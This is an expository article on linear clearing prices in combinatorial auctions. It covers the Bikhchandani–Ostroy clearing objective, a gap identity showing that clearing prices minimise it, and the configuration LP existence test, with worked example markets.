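# Linear Clearing Prices and Efficient Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions: The Bikhchandani–Ostroy Connection

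## Package auctions and what it means for item prices to clear

A combinatorial auction sells several indivisible items at once and lets bidders bid on packages of items as well as on single ones. Governments use such auctions to sell radio spectrum, and companies use them to buy transport. Linear clearing prices are the simplest prices that could settle such an auction, with one price per item that is the same for every bidder. At those prices, each bidder gets a package it likes best and the seller earns the most revenue possible. Brero, Lahaie and Seuken (2019), in *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Bayesian Learning*, explain how these prices relate to efficiency, and cite a 2002 paper by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani and Joseph Ostroy as the standard reference. An efficient division of the items creates the most value for the bidders. Any division that clearing prices support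 is efficient, and clearing prices minimise the sum of the bidders' best attainable utilities and the seller's best attainable revenue. However, many markets have no linear clearing prices.

### Why bidders care about packages

Items are complements for a bidder when a set of them is worth more than the items are worth separately. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) gives the example of a pair of shoes and two commercial examples. A mobile operator may value licences in two adjacent cities above the sum of their separate values because its customers roam between the cities, and a trucking company's cost of serving one route depends on the loads it carries on others. Airport slots are perhaps the clearest case, because an airline that buys a take-off slot needs a landing slot at the destination, and a flight with several legs needs slots at every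 stop. Stephen Rassenti, Vernon Smith and Robert Bulfin formally introduced combinatorial auctions in 1982 with the problem of allocating airport slots in mind, according to *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* (Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg, 2022).

Substitutes are the opposite case. Loosely, two items are substitutes when having one makes the other less useful, so that the pair is worth no more than the sum of its parts. An airline with one flight to schedule may be happy with the 9:00 slot or the 9:30 slot and have little use for both. (The condition that matters most for clearing prices, gross substitutes, is about demand: raising some items' prices never reduces demand for the items whose prices stayed the same.)

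Bidders can lose money when complements are sold one at a time. Suppose a bidder values two licences at 10 together and at 2 each alone. To have a chance at both, it may have to pay 5 for the first licence. If a rival then outbids it on the second, it has paid 5 for something worth 2. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues call this exposure risk. The auctioneer could try to remove the risk by bundling the items before the sale, but the right bundles may differ from bidder to bidder, and the auctioneer doesn't know them.

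Packages matter much more in some trades than in others. For London bus routes, Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2024) report in *Online Appendix B* to the published survey that in auctions of seven or more routes, most bidders submitted at least one package bid, at discounts of 5–8% against their bids on the single routes. The bidders in these auctions are selling a service, so a complementarity appears as a lower cost. The logistics arm of the retailer Sears bought trucking through package bidding from 1993, starting with 800 routes, and typically around 30% of the package bids in the final round won. Yet across the truckload auctions of a larger group of companies, bidders put fewer than 10% of routes into packages. The 2022 survey cites three explanations from earlier research: good package bids take a lot of work to construct, they are rarely the cheapest way for the shipper to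 cover its routes, and many shippers lack the systems to carry them out once awarded. The largest sums are in spectrum, where combinatorial auctions of licences had raised over fifty billion dollars by May 2020.

### Values, utility and efficient allocations

The standard model has $m$ items and $n$ bidders. A package $x$ is any set of items or, where the seller has several copies of an item, a list of quantities. Bidder $i$'s valuation $v_i$ gives the value $v_i(x)$, in money, of each package to that bidder. With one copy of each item, there are $2^m$ packages, counting the empty one. The model assumes that bidders care only about what they themselves receive. If they also cared who got the other items, each would need a value for every possible allocation, and Cramton and colleagues put the number of allocations at $n^m$.

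We also make the routine assumptions that the empty package is worth nothing and that adding items to a package never lowers its value. The second assumption is called free disposal, because a bidder can throw away what it doesn't want.

Utility is quasilinear, meaning that a bidder who receives $x$ and pays $\pi$ has utility $v_i(x) - \pi$. This rules out budget limits and bidders who value the items differently as they get poorer. It also makes the total gain easy to measure. The seller receives whatever the bidders pay, so payments cancel when we add up everyone's gains, and the total depends only on the values.

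An allocation $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ gives package $a_i$ to bidder $i$. It is feasible if it hands out no more of any item than the seller has; the seller may keep some items back. An efficient allocation is a feasible one with the highest total value,

$$V^* = \max_{a \text{ feasible}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(a_i).$$

Efficiency in this sense is silent on who pays what, and on whether the division is fair.

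Take a market with two items, A and B, one copy of each, and two bidders. Call it market S.

| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Bidder 2 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Both bidders value the pair at less than the sum of their values for the separate items (8 against 10, and 9 against 10), so the items are substitutes for both. There are four ways to sell both items. Giving both to bidder 1 yields a value of 8, and giving both to bidder 2 yields 9. Giving B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2 also yields 9, while giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 yields 6 + 5 = 11. Selling only one item yields at most 6, the highest value either bidder places on a single item. So $V^* = 11$.

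### Three kinds of price

Under linear pricing, each item $j$ has a price $p_j$, and a package costs the sum of its items' prices. In market S, if A costs 4 and B costs 3, written (4, 3), the pair costs 7.

With package prices, each package has its own price, so the pair could cost 6 or 9 even though the single items cost 4 and 3. Package prices are common if every bidder faces the same list, and personalised if bidders 1 and 2 can face different prices for the same package. Economists often call item prices linear and package prices non-linear, and they call common prices anonymous and personalised prices non-anonymous. A Walrasian equilibrium has linear, anonymous prices.

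At given prices, a bidder's demand set contains every package that gives it the highest utility. For linear prices,

$$D_i(p) = \Big\{x : v_i(x) - \sum_j p_j x_j \;\ge\; v_i(y) - \sum_j p_j y_j \ \text{ for every package } y\Big\},$$

where $x_j$ is the number of copies of item $j$ in package $x$. The empty package always competes, at utility zero, so no bidder ever demands a package that costs more than it is worth to that bidder. A demand query is the question an auctioneer puts to a bidder: which package do you want most at these prices? The answer names one member of the demand set, even if the set has several, and market S shows why this can matter.

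### The two clearing conditions

Prices are clearing prices if some single feasible allocation meets two conditions at once:

1. Every bidder receives a package from its demand set.
2. The allocation brings the seller the highest revenue that any feasible allocation could bring at those prices.

The second condition compares the seller's actual revenue with what the seller would collect from other allocations, including ones that no bidder asked for. Prices are never negative, so with linear prices the highest possible revenue is the value of the whole supply at the posted prices. An allocation falls short of that by the total price of the items it leaves unsold, so the seller's revenue is maximal if and only if every unsold item has a price of zero. There is no such simple test with package prices, because the seller's best division of the items depends on which packages have high prices.

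The table gives each bidder's utility in market S at two price lists.

| Prices (A, B) | Bidder | Nothing | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

At prices (4, 3), bidder 1 wants A. Bidder 2 is indifferent between B alone and the pair, and prefers either to anything else. If bidder 1 gets A and bidder 2 gets B, each receives a package from its demand set. Both items sell, so revenue is 7, the value of the whole supply at these prices. The prices therefore clear, and the allocation they support is efficient.

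At prices (2, 2), bidder 2 demands only the pair. Bidder 1 is indifferent between A and the pair and demands one of them. Both bidders therefore need A, but there is only one copy, so no feasible allocation satisfies them both and the prices do not clear.

Prices can also be too high to clear the market. At (7, 6) neither bidder wants anything, so giving them nothing meets the first condition. But the seller is left with two unsold items priced at 13 in total, which violates the second.

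Clearing prices are usually not unique. In market S, (4, 2) and (6, 5) also clear. Both support the same allocation, worth 11, but the seller collects 6 of that value at the first prices and all 11 at the second. The tie at (4, 3) can also mislead the auctioneer. If bidder 2 answered a demand query with the pair, the auctioneer would see two requests for A and could wrongly conclude that the prices don't clear. Raising A's price to 4.5 breaks the tie, and each bidder then has a single favourite, A for bidder 1 and B for bidder 2.

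The clearing conditions take the bidders' values as given, so they do not determine whether bidders would gain by misstating their demand.

### Where the question comes from

Economists first worked out prices for indivisible goods in the assignment model, where each buyer wants at most one item. Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann wrote about assignment problems in a 1955 discussion paper. Linear clearing prices always exist in this model. Bikhchandani, de Vries and colleagues (2002), in *Ascending Auctions and Linear Programming*, show how these prices follow from the linear program that finds the best assignment. One of the program's optimality conditions is the condition above, that an item with a positive price must go to a buyer.

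Clearing prices may not exist once buyers want several items. Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford showed in 1982 that they do exist when all buyers have gross substitutes valuations, and gave an example in which one buyer's complements are another's substitutes and no clearing prices exist. *Competitive Equilibrium in an Exchange Economy with Indivisibilities* (Bikhchandani and Mamer, 1997) gave an exact test for whether clearing prices exist under any given valuations, substitutes or not. The test compares the best allocation of whole items with the best one possible if the items were divisible. Bikhchandani and Mamer also asked whether simple mechanisms with one price per object could find the efficient allocation whenever clearing prices exist, a question that auction designers took up.

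*The package assignment model* (Bikhchandani and Ostroy, 2002) extends the assignment model from single objects to packages. It formulates the efficient allocation as a linear program and relates that program to Walrasian equilibrium. Prices in the program may be non-linear, meaning that the price of a package need not equal the sum of the prices of its objects. *Duality in Combinatorial Auctions* (2007), by the same economists, gives a short account of the idea. The allocation problem has several linear programming formulations, and the choice among them determines whether prices may vary with the buyer and with the package. If both are allowed, clearing prices exist for any valuations. Linear prices are a special case, and clearing the market with them requires stronger conditions on valuations.

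Researchers are still studying that case. In *The Economics of Equilibrium with Indivisible Goods*, Jagadeesan and Teytelboym (2025) note that Bikhchandani and Mamer's conditions are sharp but are stated in terms of integer and linear programs, and instead look for conditions based on which bundles are substitutes or complements for the buyers.

### Why auctioneers like item prices

An auction with 20 items and 10 bidders needs only 20 linear prices, one per item. Common package prices need 1,048,575 numbers, one for each non-empty package, and personalised package prices need ten times as many. A bidder can easily read 20 prices and add them up to find the cost of any package. It can also see that its rivals face the same prices, and a rising price shows where demand exceeds supply. Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction*, say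 that linear prices are the most established kind in practice because bidders find them intuitive and simple. In a combinatorial clock auction, the auctioneer posts item prices and raises them round by round. *Efficiency with Linear Prices?* attributes the popularity of this format to its simplicity and the usable price information that linear prices give.

In most of these auctions, item prices guide the bidding but do not determine what winners pay. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues know of only one real application in which winners paid linear prices computed to clear the market approximately, a course registration system at the University of Chicago's business school in the 1980s. The design in Ausubel, Cramton and Milgrom's *The Clock-Proxy Auction* keeps linear prices for as long as possible, then drops them in a last round to improve efficiency. The underlying reason, according to Feldman,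 Gravin and Lucier's *Combinatorial Walrasian Equilibrium*, is that Walrasian prices are simple, transparent and efficient but exist "only in very restrictive cases".

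## The joint objective: bidders' best utility plus the seller's best revenue

The joint objective at a given list of item prices is the sum of each bidder's highest possible utility and the seller's highest possible revenue at those prices, where each party chooses without regard to what the others choose. This sum is never less than the efficient value $V^*$, and it equals $V^*$ exactly when the prices clear the market.

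### Utility, revenue and their sum

Write $p \cdot x = \sum_j p_j x_j$ for the price of package $x$. Bidder $i$'s indirect utility is

$$U(p, v_i) = \max_{x} \{ v_i(x) - p \cdot x \},$$

which is the utility of any package in its demand set and is never negative. The maximum runs over every package up to the full supply, including packages that other bidders also want.

The seller's indirect revenue is the most it could collect from any feasible allocation,

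$$R(p) = \max_{a \text{ feasible}} \sum_{i} p \cdot a_i .$$

With linear prices, the seller's best revenue is the price of the whole supply, $R(p) = p \cdot c$, where $c_j$ is the number of copies of item $j$ that the seller has. No feasible allocation can include more than $c$, and the seller would reach this bound by selling everything to one bidder. $R(p)$ does not depend on whether any bidder would agree to that purchase.

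The clearing objective adds everything up:

$$W(p, v) = R(p) + \sum_{i} U(p, v_i) = p \cdot c + \sum_i U(p, v_i).$$

Suppose two bidders value a single item at 4 and 3. At a price of 1, they would gain 3 and 2 by buying it. Adding the seller's revenue of 1 brings $W$ to 6, although the item can create at most 4 of value. At a price of 6, neither bidder wants the item, and $W$ is again 6, all of it revenue that the seller will not receive. At 3.5, the first bidder gains 0.5, the second stays out, and $W$ is 4. $W$ is also 4 at every other price from 3 to 4, and these are the clearing prices. Outside that range, $W$ exceeds 4 by the distance from the price to the nearer end of the range. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) works this out for a family of auctions with one item and two bidders.

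Low prices make the utilities in $W$ large and high prices make the revenue large. Suppose the price of item $j$ rises by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Revenue $R$ rises by $c_j \varepsilon$, while each bidder's indirect utility falls by $\varepsilon$ for every copy of $j$ in the package it wants. So $W$ falls if the bidders together want more copies than the seller has, and rises if they want fewer. (Auctions that adjust prices round by round make use of this.)

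At clearing prices, the bidders' payments cancel against the seller's revenue, so $W$ equals the total value of the packages to the bidders. At other prices, the bidders' and seller's best choices cannot all be carried out together, so $W$ includes gains from a copy that two bidders both expect to get, or revenue that no bidder will pay.

### The gap identity

Take any non-negative prices $p$ and any feasible allocation $a$, and write $V(a) = \sum_i v_i(a_i)$ for the allocation's total value. The prices and the allocation need not have anything to do with each other. Adding and subtracting what the bidders would pay for $a$ gives

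$$V(a) = \sum_i \big( v_i(a_i) - p \cdot a_i \big) + p \cdot \sum_i a_i .$$

Subtracting this from $W(p, v)$ gives

$$W(p, v) - V(a) = \sum_i \Big[ U(p, v_i) - \big( v_i(a_i) - p \cdot a_i \big) \Big] + p \cdot \Big( c - \sum_i a_i \Big).$$

The term in square brackets is bidder $i$'s shortfall, the highest utility it could get at these prices minus the utility it gets from $a_i$. It is zero if $a_i$ is in the bidder's demand set and positive otherwise. The expression after the sum is the total price of the unsold items. It cannot be negative, because a feasible allocation never exceeds the supply, and it is zero only if every item with unsold copies has a price of zero.

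So every term on the right-hand side is non-negative, and all of them are zero exactly when $p$ and $a$ together meet the two clearing conditions. Paul Tosta and colleagues give this decomposition for single-minded bidders, each of whom wants one particular package, but the derivation above works for any valuations, even without free disposal.

### What follows from it

**$W$ is never below $V^*$.** Choose $a$ to be an efficient allocation. The identity then gives $W(p, v) \ge V^*$ at every $p$.

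**Clearing prices minimise $W$, and the allocation they support is efficient.** If $p$ clears with allocation $a$, every term on the right is zero, so $W(p, v) = V(a)$. Since $W$ is at least $V^*$ at any prices and $V(a)$ is at most $V^*$, both equal $V^*$.

**If linear clearing prices exist, every minimiser of $W$ clears.** In that case the minimum of $W$ is $V^*$, so $W(p', v) - V(a^*) = 0$ for any minimiser $p'$ and any efficient allocation $a^*$. This difference is a sum of non-negative terms, so each term must be zero. Every bidder therefore gets a package from its demand set at $p'$ and every unsold item is free, which means that $p'$ clears.

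**Any clearing prices support every efficient allocation.** If $p$ clears, then $W(p, v) = V^*$, so the same argument applies to $p$ and any efficient allocation.

Prices $p$ clear if and only if the clearing gap $W(p, v) - V^*$ is zero. Any clearing prices support every efficient allocation, so the auctioneer can search for prices and an efficient allocation separately, using whatever methods suit each problem, and then combine them.

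Nearly the same argument works for package prices, with $p \cdot a_i$ replaced by the price bidder $i$ faces for $a_i$, and the price of the unsold items replaced by $R$ minus the revenue from $a$. This difference is also never negative, by the definition of $R$.

### Who proved which part

Accounts differ somewhat on how much of this was in the 2002 paper. Soumalias and colleagues say that its Theorem 3.1 shows that clearing prices minimise $W$ but leaves open whether other prices do too. They present the claim that only clearing prices minimise $W$ as their own extension. Brero and Lahaie (2018), in *A Bayesian Clearing Mechanism for Combinatorial Auctions*, credit the 2002 paper with a stronger result for auctions where the auctioneer may price each package freely. They say it showed that clearing prices then exist and coincide with the minimisers of the objective. They add that linear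 prices may fail to reach that unrestricted minimum.

The linear programming behind Bikhchandani and Ostroy's 2002 paper supports this second account. In *An Ascending-Price Generalized Vickrey Auction*, Parkes and Ungar (2002) restate that paper's strongest program and its dual, in which the prices are the unknowns. The dual minimises the bidders' surplus plus the seller's surplus, with personalised package prices, and its optimality conditions are those of a competitive equilibrium. Bikhchandani and Ostroy wrote in 2007 that the dual problem "yields the set of pricing equilibria". For package prices, then, the claim about every minimiser seems to have already been part of the theory.

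It also had earlier forms for linear prices. In work on dynamic auctions, $W$ is usually called the Lyapunov function. *Faster Dynamic Auctions via Polymatroid Sum* (2023) credits Ausubel (2006) and Kelso and Crawford (1982) with the result that prices clear if and only if they minimise this function, provided that all buyers have strong gross substitutes valuations (a version of gross substitutes for markets with several copies of an item). In *Computing Walrasian Equilibria*, Paes Leme and Wong (2015) turned Bikhchandani and Mamer's linear program into the unconstrained minimisation of a convex function, and used it to compute clearing prices for any valuations that have them, not only substitutes. Their method requires every minimiser to clear in such markets.

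*A dynamic auction for multilateral collaboration* (2024) may give the most complete statement, for a related market where participants enter joint contracts and the prices within each contract sum to zero. Prices in that market are equilibrium prices if and only if they minimise the Lyapunov function and its minimum equals the highest total value. This version also covers markets with no equilibrium. Soumalias and colleagues give a short, self-contained proof for combinatorial auctions with general valuations and several copies of each item, which is useful even if the result is older.

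In their proof that a minimiser $p'$ clears, they take an allocation supported by some other clearing prices $p$ and assume that it sells the entire supply, so that its cost at $p'$ is $p' \cdot c$. But the definition of clearing doesn't require a full sale, because an item that nobody values can stay with the seller at a price of zero. Free disposal repairs this step, since the seller can give these items to a bidder, who pays nothing for them and is no worse off. The gap identity avoids the issue because it has a separate term for unsold items.

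### The clearing prices of market S

In market S, bidder 1 values A, B and the pair at 6, 4 and 8, and bidder 2 values them at 5, 5 and 9. The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of 11. The table shows $W$ at five price lists, with each bidder's shortfall under that allocation. Both items are sold, so the two shortfalls add up to the gap between $W$ and 11.

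| Prices (A, B) | $U$, bidder 1 | $U$, bidder 2 | $R$ | $W$ | Gap | Shortfall, bidder 1 | Shortfall, bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 3) | 2 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 6) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (7, 6) | 0 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

At prices (2, 2), bidder 2 would get a utility of 3 from B alone but could get 5 from the pair, so the shortfall is 2. At (6, 6), it would pay 6 for an item it values at 5.

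Brero and Lahaie observe that if the objective at given package prices exceeds its minimum, $V^*$, by $\delta$, transfers totalling $\delta$ are enough to get the bidders and the seller to accept an efficient trade. The identity implies the same for linear prices when $\delta$ is the gap. At (2, 2), a payment of 2 would persuade bidder 2 to settle for B. At (6, 6), a refund of 1 would be enough. The money has to come from outside, because an efficient trade creates only 11, and the bidders' best utilities and the seller's best revenue at those prices add up to more than that.

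The theorem also makes it easy to find all the clearing prices. Market S has only one efficient allocation, and any clearing prices must support it. So the clearing prices are exactly those at which A is in bidder 1's demand set and B is in bidder 2's.

For bidder 1, A has to be at least as good as each alternative:

- nothing: $6 - p_A \ge 0$, so $p_A \le 6$
- B: $6 - p_A \ge 4 - p_B$, so $p_A \le p_B + 2$
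- the pair: $6 - p_A \ge 8 - p_A - p_B$, so $p_B \ge 2$

For bidder 2, B has to be at least as good as each alternative:

- nothing: $5 - p_B \ge 0$, so $p_B \le 5$
- A: $5 - p_B \ge 5 - p_A$, so $p_B \le p_A$
- the pair: $5 - p_B \ge 9 - p_A - p_B$, so $p_A \ge 4$

Together these conditions are

$$4 \le p_A \le 6, \qquad 2 \le p_B \le 5, \qquad p_B \le p_A \le p_B + 2 .$$

On a graph with one price on each axis, the region is a pentagon with corners at (4, 2), (6, 4), (6, 5), (5, 5) and (4, 4). $W$ equals 11 inside the pentagon and on its edges, and is larger everywhere else. The allocation is the same throughout the region, so minimising $W$ determines who gets what in this market, but how much they pay can still vary considerably.

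Both prices reach their lowest clearing level at the same corner, (4, 2). This happens generally in markets with gross substitutes. *Discrete Convex Analysis* (2022) explains that in these markets the smallest minimiser of the Lyapunov function is also the smallest equilibrium price vector.

### When tied bidders ask for the same item

Only bidder 2 was tied at (4, 3), but both bidders are tied at the lowest clearing prices, (4, 2). Bidder 1 gets a utility of 2 from A, from B and from the pair, and bidder 2 gets 3 from B and from the pair. If the auctioneer sends each of them a demand query, six combinations of answers are possible, and only A from bidder 1 with B from bidder 2 is feasible. The prices still clear, even though both bidders ask for the same item in the other five combinations.

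At the lowest clearing prices, at least one bidder is tied between favourite packages unless every price is zero. If every bidder had a single favourite and some item had a positive price, the auctioneer could lower that price slightly without changing anyone's choice. The new prices would also clear, so the old ones could not have been the lowest. Soumalias and colleagues prove that, for any valuations, the prices that produce ties form a set of measure zero, so prices drawn at random from a continuous range would almost surely avoid them, but auctions don't choose prices at random.

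Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, show how bad the problem can get with an example of $n$ buyers and $n$ items, one of which is popular. Each buyer wants one item, and values the popular item and an item of its own at 1 and everything else at 0. (For one buyer, the popular item is its own.) The efficient allocation gives every buyer its own item, and the lowest clearing prices are all zero. At those prices the popular item is an optimal choice for every buyer, so if they break ties by coin toss, about half of them will try to take it. A cleverer tie-breaking rule doesn't help if the buyers must choose it without knowing each other's valuations. In a random version of the market, excess demand for the popular item averages $(n-1)/2$ whatever rule they use.

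That example depends on many exact coincidences of value. Hsu and colleagues also prove that, when each buyer wants one item and the buyers' values are generic, the number of buyers who might ask for an item at the lowest clearing prices exceeds its supply by at most one. Generic means roughly that no combination of the values, added and subtracted, cancels to zero. One extra buyer is negligible when an item has hundreds of copies, but when it has only one, as is common in spectrum auctions, two buyers may still ask for it.

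Higher clearing prices can sometimes remove all the ties. In the example of Hsu and colleagues, if the popular item costs 0.5 and each of the others costs 0.1, every buyer's only favourite is its own item. In market S, any point strictly inside the pentagon works, such as (5, 4). Paes Leme and Wong call such prices robust, and prove that under gross substitutes they exist if and only if there is just one equilibrium allocation.

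One direction of that result follows from the theorem above and holds for any valuations. If there are two efficient allocations, some bidder receives a different package in each. Every set of clearing prices supports both allocations, so that bidder must be indifferent between the two packages at those prices. For example, suppose two bidders each value a single item at 5. The only clearing price is 5, where both bidders are indifferent between buying and staying out.

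The other direction needs gross substitutes. Suppose bidder 1 values the pair AB at 4 and a single item at 0, while bidder 2 wants just one item and values either at 2. The only efficient allocation gives bidder 1 the pair. Bidder 2 is willing to buy nothing only if each item costs at least 2, and bidder 1 is willing to buy the pair only if it costs at most 4. So (2, 2) is the only clearing price list, and at those prices both bidders are indifferent between buying and getting nothing.

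How an auction tests for clearing therefore matters. Soumalias and colleagues' auction stops when the reported packages add up exactly to the supply of every item. The prices (4, 2) clear market S, but the auction would stop there for only one of the six combinations of answers. Paul Tosta and colleagues instead count prices as clearing when the gap is below a small tolerance, which handles ties correctly. They can do this because they simulate the bidders and know their values. A real auctioneer does not know those values but could ask each bidder for all of its favourite packages instead of one.

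### A minimiser exists whether or not the market can clear

If linear clearing prices exist, every minimiser of $W$ clears the market, but $W$ has a minimiser even when they don't exist. Each $U(p, v_i)$ is the largest of finitely many functions that are linear in the prices, apart from a constant, so $W$ is continuous, convex and piecewise linear. $W$ is also at least $p \cdot c$, which grows without limit as any price rises. The search can therefore stay within a bounded range of prices, where a continuous function reaches its minimum. A program that minimises $W$ will thus return a list of item prices for any valuations, whether or not those prices clear the market.

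If the market has no linear clearing prices, the minimum of $W$ is above $V^*$. Even at the minimising prices, every feasible allocation then leaves some bidder below their best utility or the seller below the best revenue. An auctioneer cannot tell this from the prices alone. One who knew the valuations could compare the minimum of $W$ with $V^*$, but computing $V^*$ means solving the hard allocation problem that prices were supposed to help with.

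An auctioneer who does not know the valuations or $V^*$ can still test prices using bidders' reported demands. If the reported packages fit within the supply and any leftover items have a price of zero, the prices clear and the allocation is efficient. If the reports conflict, the test is inconclusive, because the cause may be a tie, prices that are still too low, or a market in which no item prices clear.

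In some markets this last possibility does not arise. *Pricing Optimal Outcomes in Coupled and Non-Convex Markets* (2022) describes convex markets, in which buyers' valuations are concave and sellers' costs are convex, as they may be when goods are divisible and each further unit is worth less to the buyer. In these markets, Walrasian prices can support any allocation that maximises total value. This is not guaranteed when items are indivisible, and whether the minimum of $W$ equals $V^*$ then depends on the valuations.

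## The linear programming test for existence, and two markets that fail it

Linear clearing prices exist if and only if the minimum of the clearing objective $W$ equals the efficient value $V^*$. Bikhchandani and Mamer's test checks this without using prices. It compares $V^*$ with the highest value the bidders could reach if they could take fractions of packages. That value always equals the minimum of $W$, so clearing prices exist exactly when allowing fractions does not raise the value above $V^*$.

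### The configuration LP

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function of some unknowns, subject to linear constraints. The configuration LP has an unknown $z_i(x)$ for each bidder $i$ and each package $x$, the empty package included. It stands for the fraction of package $x$ that bidder $i$ receives. With $c_j$ copies of item $j$ on sale, the program is

$$\max_{z \ge 0} \; \sum_i \sum_x v_i(x)\, z_i(x)$$

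subject to

$$\sum_x z_i(x) = 1 \ \text{ for each bidder } i, \qquad \sum_i \sum_x x_j\, z_i(x) \le c_j \ \text{ for each item } j .$$

The first set of constraints gives each bidder one package in total, which may combine fractions of several packages. The second set keeps the use of each item within its supply.

If every $z_i(x)$ is 0 or 1, each bidder receives exactly one whole package and the objective is the total value of the allocation. Every feasible allocation is therefore a feasible solution of the LP, so the LP's optimal value $L^*$ is at least $V^*$. The difference $L^* - V^*$ is the integrality gap.

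Two mixes of packages can use the same fraction of each item and still have different values in the LP. A bidder with half of the package AB and half of the empty package uses half a copy of A and half a copy of B. So does a bidder with half of package A and half of package B. For someone who values the pair at 3 and single items at nothing, the first mix counts as 1.5 and the second as 0. The LP allows both mixes, so its solution can use the more valuable one.

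For an auction with 20 items and 10 bidders, this program has 10,485,760 unknowns but only 30 constraints, not counting the requirement that no fraction is negative.

### Deriving the dual

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program whose feasible solutions each give a bound on the first program's optimal value. We can derive the dual of the configuration LP in three steps.

Take any non-negative prices $p$ and any feasible $z$. The unused supply of each item is never negative, so adding its price to the objective cannot lower it:

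$$\sum_i \sum_x v_i(x)\, z_i(x) \;\le\; \sum_i \sum_x v_i(x)\, z_i(x) + \sum_j p_j \Big( c_j - \sum_i \sum_x x_j\, z_i(x) \Big).$$

Now collect the terms that belong to each bidder. The right-hand side becomes

$$p \cdot c + \sum_i \sum_x z_i(x) \big( v_i(x) - p \cdot x \big).$$

Finally, bidder $i$'s fractions add up to one, so the inner sum is a weighted average of the utilities that different packages would give this bidder. An average can't exceed the largest of the numbers in it, which here is the indirect utility $U(p, v_i)$. So the value of any fractional allocation is at most

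$$p \cdot c + \sum_i U(p, v_i) = W(p, v).$$

The dual looks for the lowest such bound. In its usual form it has an unknown $u_i$ for each bidder and a price $p_j$ for each item:

$$\min_{u,\; p \ge 0} \; p \cdot c + \sum_i u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \ge v_i(x) - p \cdot x \ \text{ for every bidder } i \text{ and package } x .$$

For given prices $p$, the lowest $u_i$ that satisfies all of bidder $i$'s constraints is $U(p, v_i)$, the highest utility the bidder can reach. Substituting $U(p, v_i)$ for $u_i$ reduces the dual of the configuration LP to minimising $W$ over prices, so the dual is the previous section's problem in different notation.

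The strong duality theorem of linear programming states that the two programs have the same optimal value, provided that the first has a feasible solution and its value cannot grow without limit. Both hold here, since everyone can receive the empty package and $W$ at any prices is an upper bound. Hence

$$V^* \;\le\; L^* \;=\; \min_{p \ge 0} W(p, v).$$

Prices clear if and only if $W$ equals $V^*$ at those prices. So linear clearing prices exist if and only if $L^* = V^*$, that is, if and only if some allocation of whole packages is optimal in the configuration LP. This is Bikhchandani and Mamer's 1997 criterion. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, proves it in much the same way for one copy of each item. Lahiri (2008), in *Envy-free solutions, Non-linear equilibrium and Egalitarian-equivalence for the Package Assignment Problem*, notes that the result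 extends to several copies, a case the derivation above covers through $c_j$.

Market S passes the test. Its efficient allocation is worth 11, and $W$ is also 11 at prices (4, 3). $L^*$ must therefore be 11, which means that no way of splitting packages between the two bidders creates more value.

The word "some" in the criterion matters. Suppose two bidders each value a single item at 5. Giving the whole item to either bidder is optimal, but so is giving each of them half. A solver might return the second solution, but its fractions would not show that clearing prices are missing, since a price of 5 clears this market. Clearing prices are missing only when the optimal value exceeds $V^*$.

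An auctioneer who already has an efficient allocation can also test for existence by looking for prices that support it. *Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* (2020) splits the existence question into these two steps, finding an efficient allocation and then finding prices. The first step is the hard one. In the second, the prices have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities, as they did in market S. If no prices satisfy them, the market has no clearing prices, because any clearing prices would support every efficient allocation. The list is short when bidders want few items. If none of the 10 bidders has a use for more than two of the 20 items, it contains 2,120 inequalities.

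### Complementary slackness

The gap identity carries over to fractional allocations, with the fractions as weights:

$$W(p, v) - \sum_i \sum_x v_i(x)\, z_i(x) = \sum_i \sum_x z_i(x) \Big[ U(p, v_i) - \big( v_i(x) - p \cdot x \big) \Big] + \sum_j p_j \Big( c_j - \sum_i \sum_x x_j\, z_i(x) \Big).$$

If $p$ minimises $W$ and $z$ is an optimal fractional allocation, the left-hand side is zero. No term on the right can be negative, so every term there is zero too. A bidder therefore receives a fraction of a package only if that package is among the bidder's favourites at prices $p$, and bidders use up the whole supply of any item with a positive price. These conditions, known as complementary slackness, are the two clearing conditions, except that bidders may hold fractions of packages.

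A bidder who holds fractions of two packages must therefore like them equally well at the minimising prices. So in a market without clearing prices, at least one bidder is tied between favourite packages at any prices that minimise $W$. If every bidder had a single favourite at those prices, the optimal LP solution would have to give each of them that whole package, and the prices would clear the market.

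### Market F1: one bidder's complements are another's substitutes

The smallest markets that fail have two bidders and two items. This one comes from Roughgarden's lectures; call it market F1.

| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Bidder 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Bidder 1 values the two items only as a pair. Bidder 2 wants only one item and doesn't mind which. The efficient allocation gives both items to bidder 1, so $V^* = 3$.

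Any clearing prices would have to support that allocation. Bidder 2 is content with nothing only if A and B each cost at least 2, so the pair would cost at least 4. Bidder 1 is willing to buy the pair only if it costs at most 3, so there are no clearing prices.

The LP gives the size of the failure. At prices (1.5, 1.5), the supply is worth 3 and the maximum utility is 0 for bidder 1 and 0.5 for bidder 2, so $W$ is 3.5. A fractional allocation can give bidder 1 half of the pair, worth 1.5, and bidder 2 half of A and half of B, worth 1 each. This uses each item exactly once and is also worth 3.5. No fractional allocation can be worth more than $W$ at any prices, so the prices and the allocation are both optimal, and the integrality gap is 0.5.

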